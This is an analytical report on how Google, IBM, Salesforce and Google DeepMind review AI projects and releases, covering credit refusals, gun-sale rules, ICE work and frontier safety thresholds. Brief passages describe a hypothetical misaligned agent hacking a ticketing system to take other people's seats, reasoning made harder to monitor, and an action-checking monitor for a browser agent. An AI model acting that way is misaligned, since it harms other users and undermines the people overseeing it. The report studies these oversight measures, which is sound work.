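However, courts generally publish their decisions and reasons, so anyone can learn the rule and argue that the judge got it wrong. Google has conducted hundreds of reviews but publicly described only a handful of its decisions. A court also normally hears both sides, whereas people who might be harmed by a product have no advocate in Google's reviews. Human rights experts sometimes advise the reviewers, but Google decides when to consult them.

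The ATRC could also make a rule for every future language model before anyone had asked to launch one. In this respect it resembles a regulator more than a court, which usually settles only the dispute in front of it.

Google's library of cases includes fictional scenarios, on subjects such as deepfakes, written by employees on a six-month ethics fellowship. Reviewers use them as references alongside real cases. This is a reasonable way to prepare for a technology with little history, provided that reviewers remember which cases are fictional.

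Precedents about AI can also go out of date quickly. The reviewers of the speech paper relied on the facts that the system needed good recordings and that its copies had audible flaws. By 2021 Microsoft was selling software that could reproduce a voice from a short sample, according to Reuters. A reviewer who followed the old decision without rechecking those facts could approve something much riskier.

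### Google Cloud's product and deal committees

Google Cloud sells AI to other organisations, so it needs to review both its general products and the systems that individual customers request. It had a committee for each, nicknamed "Iced Tea" and "Lemonaid". Kahn (2022) reported in *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’* that Andrew Moore, then a head of AI at Google Cloud, thought both names were acronyms whose full versions everyone had forgotten.

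Iced Tea, which appears to be formally called the Responsible AI Product Review Committee, examined technology that many customers could use. Its members assessed the opportunities and harms under each AI Principle, discussed the product live, and produced a plan to bring it into line with the principles. One proposal was software to detect whether factory workers were wearing safety equipment. Google was wary of developing it because, as Moore pointed out, managers might use it to obstruct a union and a repressive government might adapt it to track dissidents.

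Lemonaid, apparently the Responsible AI Deal Review Committee, handled custom projects at an early stage. One customer wanted to monitor callers to its support centres and infer their stress levels from their breathing and tone of voice. Google avoided the project because the software might discriminate by race or ethnicity.

The sources disagree about the size of the deal committee. Reuters describes about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers who voted on a deal in October 2020. In its 2021 update, Google describes four senior executives from different functions, with other staff contributing information. Google may have changed the committee in between, or Reuters may have counted the wider group that took part in the discussion.

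When the committee had four members, all four executives had to agree on every decision, and they could escalate cases when necessary. Any one member could therefore block either an approval or a refusal. Google doesn't specify whether it puts the customer's project on hold while a more senior body considers the disagreement.

### The loan request that Google refused

In September 2020, a financial services company asked Google Cloud to help it use AI to decide whom to lend to. Google had a strong reason to say yes, because its cloud division already had large banks as customers and expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year, Reuters reported.

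When the request arrived, Google had regarded credit as an area of concern for unfair algorithms since 2017. In 2019, Cloud's product committee considered a creditworthiness product and concluded that, with the data and technology then available, it could disadvantage people by gender, race or membership of other marginalised groups, which would conflict with the principle on unfair bias. The committee reviewed the question in mid-2020 and reached the same conclusion.

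Those decisions concerned a product for general sale, so the deal committee still had to consider the custom project. After weeks of internal discussion, it voted unanimously against the project at its October meeting, according to Tracy Pizzo Frey, who sat on both Cloud committees. The members reasoned that the system would have to learn from past lending and could repeat past discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups.

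The committee then adopted a policy of turning down all financial services deals related to creditworthiness until Google could resolve these concerns. Google confirms that Cloud paused custom work of this kind in 2020 and that the pause was still in force at the time of the 2021 update. It also says that the deal committee had decided against "many" of the credit proposals it saw that year, so some may have gone ahead before the pause.

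Compared with a series of individual refusals, a general rule makes it clearer to salespeople what to expect and stops customers from getting a better answer by approaching a different team. But the rule excludes proposals that might do some good, such as a system to help people with no credit history get their first loan. Google seems to have recognised this drawback. The committee told the sales team that Cloud hoped to develop credit applications someday, once research on unfair bias had advanced enough.

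Of the cases Google has described, this is the most convincing evidence that its review could cost the company money. But the evidence comes almost entirely from Google, and Reuters didn't name the customer. Neither account mentions the ATRC. That fits the published procedure, under which Cloud could settle a question about its own deals without the executives.

### What the 2025 revision removed

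In February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives with three broad principles. principles.design's *Google AI Principles*, a copy on an outside website, gives their titles as bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The revision also removed the list of applications that Google had promised not to design or deploy:

1. Technologies likely to cause overall harm. If there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and with suitable safety constraints.
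2. Weapons, and other technologies mainly intended or used to injure people or to help others injure them directly.
3. Surveillance technologies that gather or use information in violation of internationally accepted norms.
4. Technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The important losses are the other three items, because the first was always a balancing test. If a reviewer concluded that a product was a weapon, the old text excluded it regardless of its benefits. A reviewer now has to weigh those benefits, and supporters of a military contract can argue that national defence is a very large one.

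Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes the core of the principles as pursuing AI where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. The first objective in the 2018 version was almost the same. The revision may therefore make little practical difference for a translation tool or a photo filter, and it matters most for the few projects that the old list of banned applications would have ruled out.

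The old exclusions also needed a lot of interpretation. For example, a mapping service is not a weapon, even though an army can use it to plan an attack. In 2022 reviewers were piloting a three-step method for surveillance cases. They examined what the technology would do, then who would use it, and then which safeguards could limit the harm. An acceptable use had to be at least legitimate, legal, necessary and proportionate. Reviewers applied the method to Dynamic World, a dataset that maps land use from satellite images, and concluded that its social benefit outweighed the potential harm. Such guidance could still help reviewers weigh cases, but Google has dropped the promise it was meant to clarify.

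The credit decisions raise a similar difficulty, because they relied on a separate principle about unfair bias that is no longer on the list, although Google's 2025 content policies still included a goal of minimising unfair bias. It is unclear how Google's reviewers have worked out which of the old decisions still count.

Much of what reviewers now apply is more specific than the principles. Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024) explains that reviewers assess the risks of a model separately from those of the product built on it. By 2025, models had to meet requirements in areas such as training data quality, safety, privacy and security. The requirements for a product depended on who used it and what it could do. For instance, an application that generates audio or video must include a robust way to show where the content came from, such as Google's SynthID watermark, and one open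 to children may need parental controls. Executives with expertise in responsible AI examine the test results, safeguards and risks before making a launch decision.

These rules are easier to check than "be socially beneficial", and a product team can plan for them. But they mostly cover how to launch a product. A watermark requirement, for example, doesn't help a reviewer decide whether Google should build the product at all.

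### Whether the ATRC still exists

Google's recent descriptions of its review bodies don't name the ATRC. The 2025 report refers only to "executive reviewers" when it describes launch decisions. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) lists governance forums that include Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which approves model releases, and several forums for applications. It also lists the AGI Futures Council, whose members come from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board.

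Google's omission of the ATRC from these descriptions does not establish that it abolished the council. The council may still meet under its old name or a new one, or other bodies may have taken over its cases. Google did reorganise other parts of the system, moving the responsible innovation team into its company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity in 2022, but that does not establish that it abolished the council either.

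The AGI Futures Council doesn't look like a direct replacement for the ATRC, which decided cases. The council gives the board and management recommendations about the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The other forums on the 2026 list deal with particular launches. The emotion recognition question covered a whole class of products, including some nobody had built yet, and it is hard to tell from the list who at Google would decide a question like that today.

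## How IBM and Salesforce carry review into business units and customer contracts

IBM and Salesforce both sell technology to other organisations, so a harmful use of their AI is likely to happen inside a customer's business. IBM tries to catch such uses in advance by training employees in its business units to examine proposals. These employees send the harder ones to a central board. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, has an office that writes rules on what buyers may do with its products, and the company adds those rules to its terms of use.

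### IBM's board and the committee above it

IBM formed its AI Ethics Board in 2019. In late 2024, its co-chairs were Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy and trust officer, and Francesca Rossi, the global leader for AI ethics (IBM, 2024). Rossi, a research scientist, had led work on IBM's ethical framework since about 2015. *How IBM is preparing for a new era of A.I. ethics* (Baram, 2021) reported that she dislikes the term "ethical A.I." because she thinks the ethics lie in "the whole ecosystem" around a technology. That view suits a board that judges how technology is used, since the same forecasting software might be harmless in a warehouse but dangerous in a parole office.

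Google names no members in its descriptions of its executive council, whereas IBM has identified at least nine people on its board, mostly by quoting them in its publications. They include a research fellow, a science-policy specialist and the officers responsible for sustainability, social responsibility and workplace culture. Neither co-chair runs a sales division, but Ritika Gunnar managed IBM's data and AI software products, and John Thomas, quoted in IBM's *Balancing innovation and trust*, leads teams that build systems for clients. Members with this experience can spot practical problems that a privacy lawyer would miss, though they have the same commercial interest as the executives at Microsoft and Google. All nine are IBM employees. The anniversary report includes no rules on voting or conflicts of interest.

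The Policy Advisory Committee oversees the board. Its members are among IBM's most senior leaders, and they help set the company's strategy and its tolerance for risk, according to IBM's account of its governance framework. The board therefore judges cases within limits these executives helped set. The committee also sets IBM's objectives on regulation, according to IBM's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*, so the same group helps decide how much ethical risk the company will accept and what it will ask lawmakers to require.

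A project office attached to the chief privacy officer connects the different groups. It supports the work that follows from the board's priorities and keeps members informed about industry trends and company strategy. It also helps write the board's agenda, and so influences what the board discusses in the few hours it meets.

Business unit representatives called "focal points", whom IBM has trained in AI ethics, do the first round of review. They look for problems in each proposed use, try to reduce the risks, and refer cases to the board when they think it necessary. IBM also has a network of employee volunteers who promote its principles among their colleagues but have no formal part in deciding cases. It also draws on staff groups formed around a shared background or interest.

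### How a proposed use reaches the board

IBM calls its review of individual cases the Tech Ethics Use Case Assessment. Reviewers consider what data went into the technology, where the customer will use it, who will operate it, and whether someone could later use it for a harmful purpose that nobody intended. The anniversary report contains no worked example like Microsoft's police request, so the following case is invented.

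A supermarket chain asks IBM's consultants for a tool that predicts which employees are about to resign. The chain says it wants to plan its recruitment. The consulting unit's focal point starts by reviewing the data the chain has offered, which are shift records, pay, and sick days. The sick days would probably improve the predictions, but they would also reveal something about employees' health.

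The focal point then asks who will see the results. The chain's head office could plan recruitment with one number per store, but it wants to send each store manager a list of names. A foreseeable secondary use of that list is choosing whom to lay off. A manager who has to cut two jobs might start with the people listed as likely to leave, even though some of them may never have thought of leaving.

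The focal point could propose leaving out the sick days and reporting only store totals. If the chain agrees, the matter can probably end there without going to the board. If the chain insists on names, the focal point can send the case to the board, which might then approve the tool with guardrails, IBM's term for the safeguards attached to a use. For example, it might let only a small team at head office see the names and require the chain to delete old scores.

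This arrangement saves the board from reading hundreds of routine proposals, and a focal point in the consulting unit knows how such tools work in practice. Its weakness is the loose standard for moving a case up. IBM's focal points forward projects "as necessary", whereas Microsoft's employees have three written criteria for reporting a sensitive use. Two focal points could reasonably handle the same proposal differently, particularly if one works for a unit that is short of its sales target.

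A standard questionnaire would reduce this variation. The board's white paper on foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks, led to the AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue of more than 60 risks. IBM's governance software, watsonx.governance, includes a questionnaire that identifies the risks relevant to a proposed use. But IBM presents the questionnaire as a product feature and doesn't describe any score that would automatically send one of its own projects to the board.

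IBM built much of this system by extending its existing privacy programme. Most large companies already have people in each division who know what personal data it holds, so it makes sense to give them AI questions too. IBM calls the result "continuous compliance" and says it has helped bring products to market quickly. The risk is that reviewers come to treat ethical questions as compliance questions.

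### Whether the board can stop a project

IBM's descriptions of the board leave it unclear whether the board can block work or only advise. In one article, the board is part of a "review and decision-making process" that covers research, products and services. In another, it "defines, maintains and advises about" the company's policies and practices. In the anniversary report, its mission is to provide "governance and decision-making".

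The board's conclusions most likely stand unless the Policy Advisory Committee reverses them, since the committee oversees the board and has more senior members. But IBM doesn't state this in any of these descriptions, or say whether consultants may keep working on a project while the board considers it.

IBM mostly describes review as a way to make projects acceptable. Reviewers "mitigate" risks and put guardrails in place, and Thomas describes the board's oversight as a way to enable client projects that meet IBM's principles. Many proposals probably need only a few changes. But IBM's report on the board's influence contains no example of a refusal, though it would be an obvious place to mention them if the company regularly turned down work on ethical grounds.

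### What IBM attributes to its board

The anniversary report's chapter on the board's influence covers business, policy, research and "insights". It lists training courses, white papers, open-source tools and a research laboratory that IBM runs with the University of Notre Dame. All IBM employees receive some AI ethics training each year, and the company had trained more than 600 of its suppliers by the end of 2023. Some of these activities may prevent more harm than a review meeting would, but readers can't learn from them how the board decides a hard case.

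The most conspicuous omission from IBM's anniversary report on the board is face recognition. IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition in 2020, when the board was about a year old, and an ethics board might want credit for such a decision. Readers can't tell from the report whether the board proposed the withdrawal, approved it or learned of it from Arvind Krishna, the chief executive. The omission is only weak evidence that the board had a small part, because IBM may have wanted to write about generative AI instead.

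IBM also has a commercial reason to present the board as a success. It sells governance software that contains the board's catalogue of risks, and its consultants advise other companies on how to govern AI. Thomas says that a secondary role of the board is to serve as a model for organisations that want to set up their own. In 2021 Krishna was due to announce that IBM would share its governance structure through an alliance organised by the World Economic Forum, according to IBM's *Media Fact Sheet and FAQ Global AI Action Alliance* (2021). Outsiders therefore get more detail about IBM's organisation chart than most companies offer. But the chart is also part of what IBM sells, and a record of disputes and mistakes would make it harder to sell.

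The board's work also extends to politics. IBM counts Montgomery's May 2023 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee among the board's achievements. She argued for regulating AI according to the risk of each use, and IBM opposes a licensing system for AI. These positions are consistent with the board's own practice of judging uses, but they make it a participant in debates about how much outside supervision companies like IBM should have.

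By 2026 IBM was calling the body the IBM Responsible Technology Board, with a stated mission covering "AI and other emerging technologies". The board's work already extended beyond AI in the 2024 report, so the new name seems to describe the existing scope more accurately rather than expand it.

### How a staff protest led to Salesforce's office

Salesforce's ethics office grew out of an argument about one customer, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). In June 2018, CBP was using Salesforce's products while the US government was separating migrant children from their parents at the border. Employees wrote to Marc Benioff, the co-founder and co-chief executive, that the company's value of equality was at stake and that it should re-examine the contract. About 650 employees signed the letter, according to the Daily Herald's *How tech giant is wading into fight over Second Amendment*. They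 also wanted Salesforce to adopt ethical use policies and change how it designed its products.

Benioff responded publicly that he was proud of employees "who make their voices heard", as WNYC's *Tech Workers Demand CEOs Stop Doing Business With ICE, Other U.S. Agencies* reported. He kept the contract, and in July he announced an Office of Ethical and Humane Use, which would look for problems across the company's technology. He often called the alternative, dealing with each controversy as it came up, "ethics whack-a-mole". The employees got the policies they had asked for but not the result they wanted. That summer 32 customers signed a separate open letter about CBP, according to CIO Australia's *Marc Benioff calls for "ethical and humane use of technology"*.

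The World Economic Forum's case study of Salesforce, *Responsible Use of Technology* (2022), gives the fullest account of the office. Two of the study's four lead authors worked for Salesforce, so it is better evidence of how the company meant the office to work than of how well it worked.

Tony Prophet, the chief equality officer, led the office at first. Paula Goldman, who came from the investment firm Omidyar Network, became its first permanent head in December 2018. She had already been an outside adviser to the company's ethics council. Before she arrived, staff and consultants had drawn up a list of possible principles from international human rights agreements, and Salesforce asked all 30,000 employees to rank them. The five principles that resulted were human rights, privacy, safety, honesty and inclusion.

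The office began inside the Office of Equality, with direct access to Benioff. Salesforce later moved it into the product organisation and combined it with the teams for ethical AI, accessibility and inclusive design. That put its staff much closer to the engineers. For example, Salesforce's marketing software now flags data such as age, race or postcode that could introduce bias. But the move also placed the office inside the organisation whose products it reviews. However, the office also has access to the board of directors through quarterly meetings with a privacy and ethics committee of the board.

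Salesforce encourages product teams to submit new features for ethics review by helping them include these reviews in their annual goals. The case study describes no rule that holds back a feature if the team leaves the goal out. The ethics office has more influence over customers' terms of use for the finished product.

### From a complaint to a contract term

An employee can raise a concern with the office by email, on an internal chat channel, in a private consultation or through a confidential portal that the office shares with the legal team. The office's own researchers can also start a case. Staff then estimate how severe and widespread the harm could be and check whether an existing policy answers the question.

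If there is no precedent, the policy team investigates. Its framework has five parts:

1. How directly the use of Salesforce's technology is linked to the harm.
2. How strongly the use conflicts with the company's values and principles.
3. How much the proposed action would do to prevent or reduce the harm.
4. Which legal and political issues the company should know about around the world.
5. What other leading technology companies are doing.

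The third question keeps Salesforce from imposing some ineffective bans. If a customer could switch to a rival's software in an afternoon, a ban might make Salesforce look better without protecting anyone. The fifth question is more debatable. Other companies' policies can show that a rule is workable, but a company that waits for its competitors to act will rarely be the first to give up profitable business.

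The team consults outside experts and people whom the policy might affect, and takes a recommendation to a subcommittee of the Ethical Use Advisory Council. The council is only partly internal, because it includes outsiders such as human rights advocates and academics as well as executives and ordinary employees. The full council meets quarterly, and smaller groups meet more often. A subcommittee usually needs several meetings, with more research in between, before it agrees on a recommendation.

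Salesforce pays the outside members and the employees below vice-president for their time, and has told them that the money shouldn't affect their willingness to criticise the company. That assurance is a weaker protection than the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board, but the outside members at least don't depend on Salesforce for a career.

The council is advisory, and in 2022 the company's two chief executives, one of whom was Benioff, made the final decision. If they approve a recommendation, staff write it into the acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may not do with the software. Sales and legal teams tell affected customers. When a customer breaks the rule, the office tries to help it comply.

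The office deliberately sets policy for products and avoids making decisions about individual customers. In August 2023, Salesforce (2023) extended this approach to its newest products by announcing a separate acceptable use policy for AI.

### The 2019 rule on firearms

In May 2019, it emerged that Salesforce had changed its policy to bar retailers from using its e-commerce software to sell certain guns. The ban covered automatic firearms, 3D-printed guns and semi-automatic firearms that take a detachable magazine, according to the Washington Examiner's *Salesforce restricts services to gun vendors*. It also covered some parts, including magazines that hold more than ten rounds.

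Camping World, a retailer that Salesforce had advertised as a leading customer, sold semi-automatic guns through one of its businesses. An analyst estimated that it spent more than $1 million a year on Salesforce's e-commerce software and that switching to another supplier could cost twice as much. The rule had some force because a retailer would have to weigh that expense against its income from the guns. Salesforce applied the rule to new customers immediately, but to "a small number of existing customers" only when their contracts ended. The delay was fair to retailers that had signed under the old terms, but it let them keep selling the guns in the meantime.

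Salesforce said it had reviewed similar policies in the industry and talked to "internal and external stakeholders", according to SFist's *Salesforce Drops Customers Selling Automatic Weapons* (2019). This resembles the office's procedure. The e-commerce company Shopify had banned such sales the year before, so Salesforce had a policy to compare with. The World Economic Forum's study later cited the firearms rule as a product of the council's work.

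When the news broke, though, the Daily Herald reported that it was unclear whether Goldman had helped develop the rule. Benioff's own opinion was already public. The day after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, he called on Twitter for a ban on the AR-15 rifle, and he later pledged $1 million to a gun control group. The council may have worked carefully on the details, but it was advising a chief executive likely to welcome its conclusion. As with Google's decision to hold back face recognition, the case doesn't show what happens when the reviewers and the person in charge disagree.

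The National Shooting Sports Foundation, a firearms trade group, called the policy "corporate-policy virtue signaling" and accused Salesforce of discriminating against gun owners. The group could object because the policy was public, which would not be true of a guardrail that IBM's board quietly attached to one client's project.

### Work for US immigration agencies

The dispute over immigration returned in October 2025, when the *New York Times* reported on internal documents about a Salesforce pitch to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. The Washington Examiner's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE contract pitch* reports that the company had proposed to help ICE quickly hire 10,000 new agents. The documents included a five-page memo, a spreadsheet of possible work with ICE, and slides on how AI could help the agency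 process tips from the public, according to *Benioff's Gaffe Tarnished Dreamforce's AI Messaging*.

The American Bazaar reports that Salesforce had also worked with ICE under Presidents Obama and Biden, and describes the US government as the company's biggest client, but this pitch concerned a large expansion of enforcement. These documents show what Salesforce offered but don't establish that ICE bought it.

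In February 2026 more than 1,400 Salesforce employees signed a letter asking Benioff to cancel all active pitches for ICE enforcement and hiring, tell staff what the company already supplied to the agency, and "pause or prohibit" services that help it expand (Mint, *Over 1,400 Salesforce employees urge tech giant to drop business with ICE*, 2026). The letter followed a company event in Las Vegas where Benioff joked that ICE agents were in the building watching employees who had travelled from abroad (404 Media, *Marc Benioff 'Jokes' ICE Is Watching Salesforce Employees*). In August followers of the Buddhist monk Thích Nhất Hạnh, whose teaching had influenced Benioff, gathered outside Salesforce Tower with another letter against the ICE contracts. More than 630 individuals and congregations had signed it (Madrid-Lilly, *The Buddhist Community Calling Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff to Action*,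 2026).

By 2026, Salesforce's ethics office was more than seven years old and had several channels for employees to raise concerns. Some of those who signed may also have used them. But the number who wrote directly to Benioff suggests that they saw the decision as his, which is correct under the procedure in the World Economic Forum's study.

The office's framework also doesn't clearly explain why Salesforce would ban the gun sales and pursue the ICE work. When a shop sells a rifle or ICE recruits an agent through Salesforce's software, any harm comes later, from what the buyer or agent does. Vetting tips is more direct, because the software could influence whom the agency investigates. Judged by how directly the software contributes to harm, the tip-line work looks at least as serious as the gun sales.

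The other questions have less definite answers. Salesforce's human rights principle seems to apply to immigration enforcement, although supporters of the policy would say that ICE enforces laws passed by Congress. A refusal might achieve little if the agency could buy similar software elsewhere, but Camping World could switch suppliers too. Legal and political risks probably matter more with a government customer, which can take away other contracts. Salesforce may have reasoned this way, or the office may never have examined the pitch.

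An acceptable use policy is badly suited to this problem because it restricts what customers do with the software, and here Salesforce itself was suggesting the use. To control that, the office would need a rule about what sales staff may offer, or a requirement that they bring certain proposals to a reviewer first. Microsoft's sensitive-use criteria would probably apply to the tip-line proposal, since they cover a person's legal position, which includes immigration status.

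### Ruling on cases and writing rules

The two arrangements differ at almost every step.

| | IBM | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers judge | A proposed use | A type of use across many customers |
| Who examines it first | A focal point in the business unit | The central ethical use policy team |
| Who is above the reviewers | Policy Advisory Committee | The chief executives, as of 2022 |
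| Usual result | Guardrails for a project | A term in the acceptable use policy |
| Outside members | None among those IBM has named | Yes |

Much of the difference between the two companies' approaches comes from what they sell. IBM's consultants build systems for particular clients, so a board can change the design before anyone uses it. Many of Salesforce's customers use the same software for different purposes, and there are too many to review individually. A rule can cover all of them at once, and they can read it before signing.

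The firearms policy, however, makes no exception for careful dealers, and it doesn't restrict careless dealers who sell only guns it doesn't cover. IBM's board could in principle distinguish between such customers, just as it could approve the supermarket's resignation tool for head office but not for store managers. The drawback of this flexibility is that similar clients may get different answers without finding out.

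A company can both decide individual cases and set general rules. Google Cloud's deal committee refused one lender's request and then stopped taking similar work. IBM's board decides cases and also contributes to a company-wide baseline of AI requirements.

Enforcement depends on whether the supplier can see what the customer is doing. Salesforce's best-known rule is unusually easy to police because anyone can check a retailer's website to see whether it still sells a banned rifle. It is much harder to observe how an immigration agency uses tips from the public, or whether a supermarket keeps a list of names at head office, as it promised IBM.

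## How Google DeepMind approves research and model releases

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops the Gemini models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other services. It has to make some decisions earlier than IBM and Salesforce, which mostly judge what customers do with finished software. A DeepMind project may be only a research proposal or a model not yet built into a product. Several internal groups review this work, and most of them only give advice.

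### The Responsibility and Safety Council

The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC), a long-established internal review group at Google DeepMind, evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. It can therefore examine a study or partnership that will never lead to a product. In March 2026 its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice-president for responsibility, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*.

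The fullest description of the RSC's work dates from October 2023, when the laboratory answered questions the British government had asked in September about its safety practices, ahead of an international summit. Google DeepMind (2023) wrote that the council had held regular review meetings for more than five years, so it was already meeting by late 2018. Its members are senior leaders who serve in rotation and are meant to represent the laboratory's teams and functions. A junior researcher with doubts about a project would still need to persuade someone more senior to raise them.

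Before a new or updated model reaches the council, the company's Responsible Development and Innovation team considers whether it poses ethical or safety risks. If the team sees a possible risk, it works with the developers on a standard document called an Ethics and Safety Assessment, which describes the model's risks and benefits, how each might come about, and the safeguards they plan to add. They revise the assessment as development continues. Sometimes they consult outside experts, as they did before releasing the AlphaFold Database, a collection of predicted protein structures.

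This gives the RSC better information than an ordinary intake form would. The developers know the model best but also want to finish it, so it helps that a second team works on the assessment. The process also depends less on teams volunteering than Google's wider AI Principles reviews, which teams apply for. But the only condition for starting an assessment is that a model "may pose risks", and the Responsible Development and Innovation team has to judge what that means.

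The RSC reads the assessment and the test results, then recommends whether development or deployment should go ahead and on what conditions. It can also prompt Google DeepMind to invent a new safeguard, and the company gives the SynthID watermark as an example.

The RSC's power to make recommendations is advisory, and the laboratory's more recent description of the council as "advising and partnering with" its teams also suggests an advisory role. Still, a project leader would probably find it hard to ignore a council co-chaired by the chief operating officer. Google DeepMind does not explain in either description who makes the final decision if the council recommends stopping a project, or whether work continues in the meantime.

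The 2023 reply also mentions a Google-wide Responsible AI Council, in which senior executives assess "novel and high-risk issues" in developing and deploying models. Its role sounds much like that of the Advanced Technology Review Council, so it may be the same council under a new name or a replacement for it. Google DeepMind doesn't explain how the two councils are related.

### The AGI Safety Council

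A second group, the AGI Safety Council, deals with extreme risks from future systems. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads it. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. It says that the council analyses AGI risks and recommends safety measures, so the council's power is also advisory.

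Google DeepMind's *AGI Safety Manager*, a 2024 job advertisement, divides the risks the council considers into misalignment, misuse and structural risks. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. For example, a system asked to book cinema tickets might hack the ticketing software to get seats that other people have already bought. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses the system to do harm. Structural risks come from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, even if none of them is clearly at fault.

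The new manager would be the council's first operational employee and would help define its role and how it worked, so the council evidently had a subject and a leader before it had settled its procedures. The manager would also join the Responsible Development and Innovation team, which prepares assessments for the RSC, so both councils relied on the same staff for much of their information.

The two councils work together on AGI research. The RSC alone would presumably review a plan to share patient data with a hospital, but a training method that made a model's reasoning harder to monitor would concern both councils. The division becomes less clear as ordinary products become more capable. A new Gemini model could raise questions about both children's safety and cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind doesn't explain in its descriptions of the councils which one would prevail if they disagreed.

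### Who approves a release

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum has a more definite power than either council. Google says in its February 2026 progress report that the forum "approves model releases", so a model needs its approval before release. Google reviews applications, the products it builds on the models, separately through its launch system, central reviews by risk experts, and several forums for particular kinds of application.

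The AGI Futures Council, the group of Google managers and Alphabet directors, does different work from Legg's similarly named group. It discusses how to spread the benefits of AGI, which safety and security problems to tackle first, which ambitious scientific projects to support, and how to advance national and international standards. Its recommendations go to the board and management, so some directors help write advice that they later receive.

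| Body | What it considers | Stated power |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Google DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations | Recommends |
| AGI Safety Council | Extreme risks from AGI | Recommends |
| Launch Review forum | Model releases | Approves |
| Application review forums | Products built on models | Review launches |
| AGI Futures Council | Long-term opportunities and risks of AGI | Recommends |

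Google's Chrome browser illustrates why applications need their own review. When Google let Gemini carry out tasks in Chrome, the model became able to spend a user's money. Google made the browser ask the user to confirm purchases, social media posts and the use of passwords. It also added a second AI model that checks each proposed action and blocks those that don't match the user's intention. Launch Review's members could hardly have specified all these safeguards when they approved the underlying model, unless they already knew it would be used in the browser.

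Google doesn't include the RSC or the AGI Safety Council in its list of governance forums, although Google DeepMind still presented both as active a month later. The simplest explanation is that the councils advise and Launch Review decides, since the RSC made recommendations about deployment in 2023. Or the RSC may now focus on research and collaborations and leave finished models to Launch Review. Google describes Launch Review in a single clause, without identifying its members or who can reverse its decisions, so it's hard to tell whether Launch Review can block releases as well as approve them.

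### Capability thresholds and the safety case

Release decisions rely partly on evidence from the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's procedure for models that could contribute to severe harm. In 2023, before it had a framework, the laboratory was considering assigning each model to a risk category before training. The category would determine the model's safeguards, which would stay in place unless an expert committee agreed to relax them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* dates the first version of the framework to May 2024 and lists three later versions, the most recent from April 2026.

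The framework relies on capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. A model at one of these levels could pose a severe risk if Google added no safeguards. The thresholds cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, among other dangers. A newer threshold covers harmful manipulation, the ability to manipulate users systematically and substantially in conversation, in ways that someone could exploit to do severe harm.

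Testing has to detect such abilities before a model fully acquires them. In a submission to the international reporting scheme that Microsoft also uses, Google (2025) describes "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold. A model that crosses this threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. If testers measured hacking skills every three months, for instance, they would have to set the threshold low enough to allow for three months of progress. Google may test more often or move the threshold if models improve faster than it expected. The testers also give the model extra software and tools, because outsiders might do the same after release.

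Under the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind next prepares safeguards and a safety case. Google DeepMind (2025) defines a safety case as an assessable argument that the severe risks from a model's critical capabilities have been reduced to an acceptable level. For a model with dangerous biological knowledge, the argument might rest on training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering user prompts, and monitoring for suspicious accounts. The "appropriate corporate governance body" then reviews the safety case and must approve it before the model can become generally available. Google DeepMind continues to update the safeguards and the safety case after release.

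This is a clear statement of blocking power, but the phrase doesn't specify which body holds it. It could mean Launch Review, either of the two safety councils or a Google-wide committee, and the body might vary by model. If the RSC reviewed a safety case, it could block that release, although its role is usually advisory.

The rule as stated applies to general availability, the last stage of a launch. Google first releases a product to its own employees, then to trusted outside testers, and then to a small share of its users. Many people could therefore have access to a model before its safety case had to pass. The September 2025 version narrowed this gap by also requiring safety case reviews for large-scale internal use once a model reaches certain critical levels (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

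That version also requires "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025). This requirement is useful because test scores alone don't establish whether a model is safe enough, and without it each group of reviewers could assume that another group had made that judgment.

A model just below a critical threshold may also be worrying. In April 2026 Google DeepMind introduced Tracked Capability Levels for some risks, and a model that reaches one gets a proportionate assessment and safeguards before it becomes critical. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes a second change, a higher security standard for misuse risks that adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups other than governments. Security affects release decisions because someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can use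 the model even if reviewers decide against releasing it.

### Gemini 3 from tests to release

Google cites Gemini 3, released in late 2025, as an example of its process. As part of their work, testers described scenarios in which a model might help someone cause harm and estimated how severe each would be. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, these estimates are highly uncertain because there is little historical data. The laboratory still considers them useful for deciding which scenarios to prioritize and for indicating how much more harm an attacker might do with the model's help.

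It is reasonable to use a rough number to rank scenarios, because a ranking can still be useful despite large errors as long as the worst scenarios remain near the top. A release decision is more sensitive to such errors, because reviewers have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable in absolute terms. An estimate that is ten times too low could reverse that judgement without changing the order of the scenarios.

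The evaluators compared Gemini 3 with the framework's critical levels, and red teams tried to make it misbehave. Google reports that the model was less inclined to flatter users or agree with them and was better protected against misuse for cyberattacks. It also got better at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. These improvements, presumably over earlier Gemini models, don't establish how far Gemini 3 was from a dangerous threshold. A model can resist misuse better than its predecessor and still be more dangerous because it is better at writing malicious code.

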